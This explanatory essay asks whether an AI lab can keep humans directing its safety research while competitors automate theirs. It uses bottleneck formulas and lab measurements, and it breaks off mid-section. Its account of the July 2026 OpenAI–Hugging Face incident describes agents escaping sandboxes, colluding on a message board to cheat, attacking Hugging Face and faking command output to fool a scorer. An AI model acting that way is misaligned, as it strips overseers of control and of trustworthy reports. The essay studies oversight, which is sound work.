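# Whether an AI lab can keep humans in charge of safety research while its competitors automate theirs

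## What it means for humans to be in charge of safety research

In human-directed safety research, people choose the questions about how to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe, judge the results and decide what the lab acts on, though AI may do much of the work. In fully automated research, AI systems choose, run and judge the work without human decisions. The companies that build the most capable models now work between the two. They do much of their research with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little step-by-step instruction, and the staff who used to write the code and run the experiments spend more of their time supervising. If competitors moved to full automation, a company that kept people in charge of its safety research would have to accept whatever delay those people add, and it is unclear whether any company could do so for long.

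### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable current AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by processing a very large amount of it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good answers and actions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that this second stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

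Research also involves a lot of work outside those two stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides it broadly into research and engineering, where engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training runs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, lists more than sixty narrower tasks. The tasks fall into six groups, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) labels decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

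Capabilities research aims to make models more capable, for instance better at mathematics or more reliable over long tasks. Safety research aims to make them safe, through work such as testing whether a model deceives its users, training it not to, and monitoring agents for harmful actions. The two overlap a good deal. The honesty and coding skill that Kaplan describes come from the same stage of training, and a model that reports its own mistakes is both safer and easier to sell.

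Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to separate safety research from capability research. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called both numbers conservative because it had classed work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. A lab that wanted people to direct its safety research while automating everything else would have to decide whether each of these mixed projects counted as safety research.

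### Choosing, judging and deciding

OpenAI says that people in its research choose what matters most, judge which findings deserve more work, and make the final decision on whether to expand, halt or release a system. A lab can hand any one of these tasks to AI and leave the rest to people.

When people choose the research questions, a team decides, for example, to spend the next two months on deception rather than on the model's resistance to misuse. The team also decides what counts as deception, which surely includes outright lies and perhaps also misleading true statements or silence about a bug in the model's own code. If an AI system chooses, it looks through the lab's test results and picks the failure it can most easily reduce. That may well be a sensible choice, but the system would be unlikely to pick a kind of deception that no existing test detects, and people who saw only the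 finished projects could not easily notice the omission.

Suppose the project produces a new training method that cuts the share of test conversations in which the model lies from 10% to 2%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test or to mislead in ways the test misses. Judging the results means working out which happened, by reading transcripts, building a different test and debating what conclusions the results justify. People do this slowly and can read only a sample of the transcripts. An AI judge can read them all, but if it shares the fault under study, or has another reason to pass bad work, the lab will be told that a method works when it does not.

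Someone must then decide whether to use the method in the next model and whether to delay a release for it. People making these decisions can still object to a poor judgement made earlier in the project. If AI makes them instead, the method enters the next training run without human approval, and the resulting model may do safety research itself.

A person can also hold one of these powers in name only. For example, a manager who approves two hundred AI-written conclusions a day formally judges them all but has examined almost none.

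The main reason to keep people in these roles is that nobody yet knows how to confirm that a capable model is aligned, meaning that its aims match what its makers intend. Kaplan concludes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build successively better AI models, without human oversight. A model that may not be aligned is also a poor choice as the only judge of research into its own alignment.

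A serious argument against keeping humans in charge is that it could make safety research too slow. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and might help solve problems that people have not solved. It also warns that safety work may fail to keep pace with capabilities. If capabilities research speeds up while safety research moves only as fast as its human judges, they will stay in control of a field that falls further and further behind the systems it studies. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to trust AI judgement too early or to reach sound conclusions too late.

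### How much of the work AI already does

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The levels, AL0 to AL5, are listed below and illustrated with the deception project.

| Level | AI's part in the task | In the deception project |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Researchers write the test, run it and read the answers |
| AL1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | A researcher asks a model for a few test questions |
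| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | A model drafts the test code and a researcher checks it all |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the calls | A model builds and runs the test; a researcher picks each next step |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | A researcher asks for a method that halves deception, then accepts or rejects it |
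| AL5 | Autonomous: works from end to end with little or no human involvement | A model finds the problem, fixes it and applies the fix |

The scale applies to individual tasks, so a lab can be at several levels at once. It could leave monitoring its computers to AI at AL5 and still set its research priorities at AL1. Humans can therefore direct safety research even when much of it is automated, provided they keep the tasks that involve judgment and decisions. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and adds that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

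Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this scale. In August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to an index based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Soni reported that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, which must include much of the work Claude led, since the two shares add up to more than 100%. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. With that many agents, an automatic or human check of each action would have to be very fast. Anthropic said that it screens every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 20,000 actions.

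The 26% figure doesn't show who chose the questions. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) describes the move from "collaborates" to "leads" as a risk that AI will make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Epoch AI's wording for AL4 is milder, since a person still makes the request and approves the output. A task that Claude leads could be a week of debugging or a plan for the next quarter, which have very different implications for human control.

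By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, yet high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That fits the company's statement that people still set the priorities, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI measured the volume of text, and a decision that directs a month of coding may take one paragraph. The frequency of human intervention is better evidence. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and plans for that system to work under human supervision too.

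Google DeepMind has been less specific. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between October 13 and November 18. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026), and he said that people would continue to oversee it.

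None of these labs has fully automated its research, and the hard version of the question concerns a near future, though observers disagree about how near. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, recorded that some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming. By November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Anthropic has sketched a future without full recursive self-improvement, in which efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of direction. According to The Decoder's summary, a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more.

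### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. Agents that could not solve their tasks got around those controls and set up a message board on a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them used the board between July 7 and July 13 to help one another cheat on the test, and that some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers' most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the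 road ahead* (2026), most already had the answers they needed, and the break-in did not improve their scores. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before a security alert on July 19 led staff to uncover the activity. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

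People were in charge at OpenAI throughout, in the sense that they had set the test and could stop it, but they did not know enough about what was happening. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant and let the tests resume. In more than 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined, agents had also faked the output of a command, which is evidence that a human judge would rely on. The fakes that the investigators saw were crude trials aimed at the scorer, and agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigation was brief and did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

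The incident changed the debate about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), cited it and AI's growing ability to build its successors as the two reasons labs should slow down. A few days before that essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). More than 1,350 employees of frontier labs have signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asks for international work on ways to manage the pace.

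### When a policy is stable

A policy is stable if a lab has no sufficient reason to drop it, given what its rivals and governments do. It can be stable even if it puts the lab at a disadvantage, as long as dropping it would be worse for the lab. Because stability depends on what others do, a rule that people must judge every safety result could be easy to keep while all the leading labs have one, but hard to keep a month after the strongest rival drops it.

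Connor Martin, a national security fellow, describes the labs' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. In the textbook dilemma, each side gains by defecting even if it is certain the other will hold back. Martin's description allows for a problem that is easier to solve, in which each lab would hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

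A policy of human-directed safety research can fail in two ways. First, the lab may abandon it, either openly, by announcing that AI judgement is now good enough, or gradually, as reviewers approve more and read less until the judging has moved from AL3 to AL5 without anyone having decided that it should. Second, the lab may keep the policy but become irrelevant because its rivals' models are so far ahead. Customers and researchers would leave, governments would consult someone else, and the lab's careful findings would concern systems much weaker than the dangerous ones.

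Fear of irrelevance is also the most likely reason a lab would abandon the policy. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding strategy as a middle way between building too fast and leaving the technology to others, based on a bet that a careful company can also succeed commercially. For safety research, that bet depends first on how much human decisions slow the work.

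## How a human step limits the speed of research

Suppose the deception project took ten months before AI agents arrived. People spent one month choosing the question, judging the results and deciding what to do about them, and the other nine writing code, running tests and sorting data. If agents now do the nine months of work fifty times faster, it takes about five and a half days, but the part people still do takes a month. The whole project takes a little over five weeks, 8.5 times faster than before. A competitor that used agents for all of it would finish in six days.

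### The bottleneck formula

Call h the share of the original time that needs people, and s the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes h for the human part and (1 − h)/s for the rest, so the whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly run on many processors at once. However fast AI becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h. The table gives the results for s = 50. Its last column shows how many times longer the project takes under human direction than under full automation.

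| Share of time that needs people (h) | Speed-up | Limit however fast AI gets | Price of human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 0 (full automation) | 50 | none | 1 |

If people keep a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster than they would, the work takes 1 + h(s − 1) times as long as it would if fully automated. With h at 0.1, that is 1.3 times as long when AI is four times faster than people, 5.9 times at fifty and about 51 times at five hundred. As AI improves, the same policy could therefore slow a lab slightly one year and severely a few years later. Fifty is a guess about the future, since the median researcher in a March 2026 poll at Anthropic estimated only a fourfold gain in output.

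Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of its work, which would cap the speed-up at between 11 and 100 times. But h also includes the time people spend judging results and the time results wait to be judged. If a reviewer needs two hours for a result but only gets to it after two days, the project loses those two days. Anthropic has already had this problem. Human code review became a new bottleneck as its agents produced more code, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

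Running several projects at once recovers a little of the lost time, because people can judge one while agents work on another. With h at 0.1 and s at 50, this raises output from 8.5 times the old level to at most 10 times. At that limit the reviewers are busy all day, and more agents would only lengthen their queue.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that the human share of the work would not shrink by itself as agents take on bigger projects. Liang treats a task as a long series of decisions, some fraction of which the agent cannot predict from what it already knows. People have to specify those decisions, check the output and correct mistakes, so a task twice as long needs about twice the human effort. A better agent lowers the effort per decision, but the total still grows with the task unless the agent needs no human help. Liang concedes that much of this follows from the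 assumptions. An agent that learned its user's intentions during the task could break the pattern, as could a single high-level instruction that settled many later decisions. Those exceptions help less when a lab has decided that people must judge the results, because people then have to do that work even where the agent would have been right without them.

### Experiments as a second bottleneck

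People are not the only slow part of research. To find out whether a new method reduces deception, a lab has to train a model with it, and that takes as long as it takes on the chips the lab has. If e is the share of the original time that goes to experiments nobody can speed up, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / (h + e + (1 − h − e)/s)

If experiments that automation can't speed up take 30% of the time, and s is still 50, full automation speeds up research only 3.2 times instead of 50. If people do a further 10% of the work, the speedup falls to 2.4. The fully automated lab is then 1.3 times as fast as the lab directed by people, down from 5.9 times without the slow experiments, mostly because the experiments slow down the fully automated lab.

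The slowdown factor also has an upper limit. As AI gets faster, the factor approaches 1 + h/e, which is 1.33 in this example. It can be lower if people work while experiments run. A team can read last week's transcripts while this week's model trains, and if all its judging fits into such gaps, human direction adds no delay. That only works when the team can choose the next experiment without first judging the last one. A law that made every lab wait before using a new model in research would have a similar effect to slow experiments, because it would delay automated rivals too.

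Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, described two bottlenecks in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He said that if people still had to approve decisions about ethics, safety or legality, they could hold back progress even with AI that thought a hundred times faster, and he called this potentially "a very sensible bottleneck". The other was the need for large experiments, which he considered the strongest objection to the idea that AI would make progress ten times faster. He didn't find it decisive, since millions of AI researchers might find ways around it.

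How much human direction slows a lab depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, a disputed question that has little to do with human judgement. If extra thinking can make up for most of the shortage, the time spent on experiments would shrink towards zero, and the month of human work would account for nearly all the time a project takes. If it can't, a fully automated lab would spend most of its time waiting for experiments, and a lab that kept people in charge would be only a little slower.

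### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

Economists usually write research output R as a function of two inputs, computing power K and the labour of thinking L, whether people or AI systems supply it:

R = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight on computing power. The important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing power per worker.

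When σ is above 1, labour and chips are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements and ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output can never exceed a^(1/ρ) times K. When σ is exactly 1, output has no ceiling, but each increase in labour raises it by less than it would if the two were substitutes.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates the most that unlimited AI labour could speed up progress on today's chips, with equal weights on the two inputs. A ceiling of C on this speed-up acts roughly like an experiment share of 1/C, so when AI is very fast, human direction slows research by a factor of about 1 + hC. The last column below uses that approximation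 with people needed for 10% of the time (h = 0.1).

| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling on the speed-up | Price of human direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 4.2 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 11 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 103 |
| 1 or more | none | no limit |

Raising σ from 0.71 to 0.91 turns human direction from a nuisance into a disadvantage that no lab could accept and stay competitive. Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which covers most of the range in the table.

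Critics at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, took a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that a shortage of computing power would soon stop any acceleration. Their view belongs to a broader economic tradition. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a chain of interdependent tasks, so that even infinite output of some tasks leaves the total finite. Growth speeds up slowly in their simulations. Even if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, incomes would not explode until around 2060, once machines had taken over the last "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the weak link is often a human choice. Computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. However, Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below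 1, and their data describe whole industries, so their results can't establish what σ is inside an AI lab.

Forethought gives several reasons to think it is higher there. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but AI could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms take years to reorganise around a cheap input. AI might reorganise in days or weeks.

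Forethought's most interesting argument is that computing power matters to research only because it lets a lab run experiments. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful, and that these grow as the models do. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. It concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1, so computing power would become a serious limit only after AI progress had sped up a great deal.

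That reply depends on where past progress came from. According to Epoch AI, much of it may have come from better data and from a few innovations that help most in very large training runs. If so, labs could have kept progressing with fewer large experiments because each one was much larger, and a fixed stock of chips would be a bigger problem than the last decade suggests. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, also says in a guest post for Epoch AI that the crux is whether the key improvements scale from small models to large ones. If researchers can find them on small models, a lab can replace a few big experiments with many small ones and a lot of thought.

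The most direct attempt to measure σ in AI research gave two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on wages, staff numbers and the price of computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the labs' computing power per employee changed as it became cheaper relative to labour. When they treated computing power itself as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing power. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to about −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

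The difference arises because computation became cheaper while each frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and because labs rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, they assumed it was always a third of what training used. That figure comes from a report about one lab in one year. If the true ratio varied, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong.

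Even unlimited chips would not remove every delay, since some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of experiments. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a lab with about 3.5 times a rival's computing power might do research only 1.9 times as fast. These limits apply equally to fully automated labs, so they too reduce how much speed a lab loses by keeping humans in charge.

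In a note on a paper they wrote with seven other economists, two researchers at METR (2026) consider possible bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems the fairest reading, so how much human direction slows research remains very uncertain. A lab has better evidence about its own case than economists do. Reviewers slow its research a lot if chips sit idle until a reviewer is free, but only a little if its agents are usually waiting for chips anyway.

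### Stretching human judgement

The substitution formula can also take human work and AI work as its two inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it this way to model research in which only people can do a share h of the tasks. With unlimited AI labour, research can speed up by a factor of at most h^(−1/(1−σ)). If σ is zero, no amount of AI work can make up for missing human work, and the limit is again 1/h, or 10 when h is 0.1. With the paper's central value for σ of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, the limit for the same h is about 366.

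With AI labour worth fifty times the human labour, the lab in this model does about 42 times as much research as before, compared with 10 times if σ were zero. Full automation would give 51 times, so keeping people for a tenth of the tasks appears to slow research by less than a fifth. But the number of people hasn't changed, so each piece of research gets about a quarter of the human attention it would get at a tenfold speed-up. Requiring people to judge every result as thoroughly as before would bring σ back to zero and limit the speed-up to tenfold. To go faster, the lab has to let people judge some of the work less thoroughly, though it can choose which work.

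A fixed human share of research also limits progress over time. New ideas get harder to find, so in Tadepalli's model AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and staff only if AI becomes cheaper to run and the human share keeps shrinking, both quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulated cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also omits the computing power that experiments need. A lab that froze the human share of all its research would eventually slow down, however cheap its AI became. If it froze the share only in safety research, that work could fall ever further behind capabilities research, the danger OpenAI warns of.

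The easiest way to save time is to stop having people review work that a machine can check. Liang points out that code with good tests and mathematics with formal proofs need far less human checking than strategy or design. In the deception project, automatic tests can confirm that the code runs correctly. People still have to judge whether the test conversations measure deception, and they can use the time saved to do that.

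Reviewers can also check results in weekly batches instead of one at a time. They lose less time switching between subjects, and they see related results side by side, which makes contradictions easier to spot. But the agents must either wait for the weekly review, which adds to the delay, or build on results that nobody has checked. At fifty times the old speed, a week of unchecked work equals almost a year at the old pace. If a reviewer then finds a mistake in the first day's results, the lab may have to throw out everything that followed, which gives the team a strong reason to decide that the mistake doesn't matter.

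Sampling saves more time but misses rare faults. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation in a thousand. A reviewer who reads 300 transcripts chosen at random has about a 74% chance of seeing no deception at all. Reading about 3,000 lowers that chance to 5%. The lab could have an AI system pick out suspicious transcripts instead. When Anthropic looked back at bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of them. This would have helped, since the engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two thirds would still have got through. Reviewers who read only the transcripts an AI system flags would also miss whatever it misses. Reading some others at random helps catch these cases, but uses up some of the time saved.

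A lab can also ask people to decide at fewer points. Liang calculates how far apart these points can be. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row without error. For an 80% chance of no errors between checks, a person has to check about every 22 steps. If the agent gets 99.9% of its steps right, checking every 223 steps is enough. Better agents therefore justify fewer checks, but the lab has to know how reliable its agents are, and Liang notes that learning this takes experience in proportion to the amount of work. Some of that experience goes out of date when the lab starts using a new model.

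When people check the work less often, they also lose some of their influence over its direction. Between checks, an agent might leave out some data, drop one explanation and pursue another, without doing anything that counts as an error. People who see only the finished study will rarely know about these choices.

Hiring more reviewers can recover some of the lost speed, but human judgement is rarely easy to divide. If it divided perfectly, twice as many people could do the month of human work in two weeks, and the ten-month project would speed up 14.7 times instead of 8.5. Ten times as many people would speed it up 36 times. In practice, two people can read twice as many transcripts, but they won't settle what counts as deception in half the time, and they have to keep each other informed. The number of pairs who may need to confer rises from 45 with ten reviewers to 190 with twenty. In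 Liang's model, the best team size falls as agents improve, because each person's agents produce more work for colleagues to keep up with. Trammell expects similar trouble with AI researchers, who are useful in large numbers only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Larger review teams also make it less likely that anyone sees the whole programme. If five projects each show a slight sign of the same fault and five different people review them, all five projects may pass.

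Any of these savings, pushed far enough, leads to the manager who approves two hundred conclusions a day. If reviewers work the same hours while the lab's output grows fiftyfold, a result that used to get an hour of attention gets 72 seconds. In the lab's records, this drop will look like a gain in efficiency. The approval rate doesn't show whether the reviews are real, because reviewers approve nearly everything both when the agents' work is very good and when the reviewers have stopped reading it. The lab could check by adding results with known flaws to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

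## What measurements show about the speed that human direction costs

No fully automated lab exists yet, so researchers cannot compare one with a human-directed lab to see how much human direction slows the work. Instead, they have measured how much AI speeds up labs that people still direct, and how well AI agents carry out small safety projects alone.

### Progress at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

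The most detailed measurement of a single lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

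Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
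| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other labs. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

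METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that guess substantially uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors besides AI probably mattered in late 2025.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's private central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face incident, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

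Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than double the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
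2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is exactly 1, labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar gain of about twelve times. But the second step depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.71, a 2.5-fold software speed-up would need about eleven times the labour instead of six, and at 0.5 no amount of labour would be enough.

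All these figures describe a lab that people were still directing. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. So human direction did not stop Anthropic from roughly doubling its pace. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, the bottleneck formula implies that the work people still do took up at most a tenth of the original research time, unless they now do it less thoroughly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That is evidence against human review already severely slowing capabilities research, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have gone without any human review, or whether its safety research sped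 up as much.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind, even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

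Kavukcuoglu's remark in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's gains seems to contradict this, but the two statements may be about different things. The News International describes the process as AI helping scientists design, train and debug new models. A lab could benefit from such help for years without its rate of progress changing much, and it could release models more often without each one being a bigger step. Kavukcuoglu might also have been describing a real change since October. But the interview included no measurement of the speed-up, so the October report remains the better evidence of the effect's size.

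The people steering that 88% of code changes may not explain the lack of a speed-up, because people also took part in most of the work at Anthropic, where progress seems to have doubled. The labs may differ in how much their staff review, what limits their experiments, or how their indexes work, and comparing the two labs can't separate these causes.

### Trials with software developers

To isolate AI's effect on speed, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers felt that AI had made them faster (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR also found that code written by agents often passed automatic tests but very rarely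 passed a manual review.

The slowdown in the first trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools are much better. The follow-up is more useful because it shows how hard the question has become to study. METR (2026) began this second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, but both intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

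METR considers even these results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Other developers declined to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

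Anthropic's own figures don't show how much human direction slows research. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) showed that two very different situations could produce the same eightfold increase. AI might speed up coding at least 23 times while extra code adds little because researchers are short of something else, or it might speed up coding much less while extra code is very valuable. Human judgement could be a serious bottleneck in the first case, but a lab can't tell which case it is in by counting lines of code.

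Surveying staff also has problems. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating productivity gains from AI. In another survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. If AI makes it quick to produce charts that nobody would otherwise have made, a researcher can truthfully report working much faster while producing little extra value. This difference matters a lot for human direction, which is partly meant to stop a lab from doing fast work that isn't worth doing.

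### Safety projects that agents ran alone

Anthropic has tested more directly whether agents can do safety research without people. In April 2026, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of *When AI builds itself*, Claude carried out an open-ended safety project, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and revising its approach without human instruction at each step. In a separate internal test of research optimisation, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled researcher reaches about fourfold in four to eight hours. Those numbers measure how good the solutions were, so they don't mean that research as a whole would go thirteen times faster without people.

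A much larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, made-up claims, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

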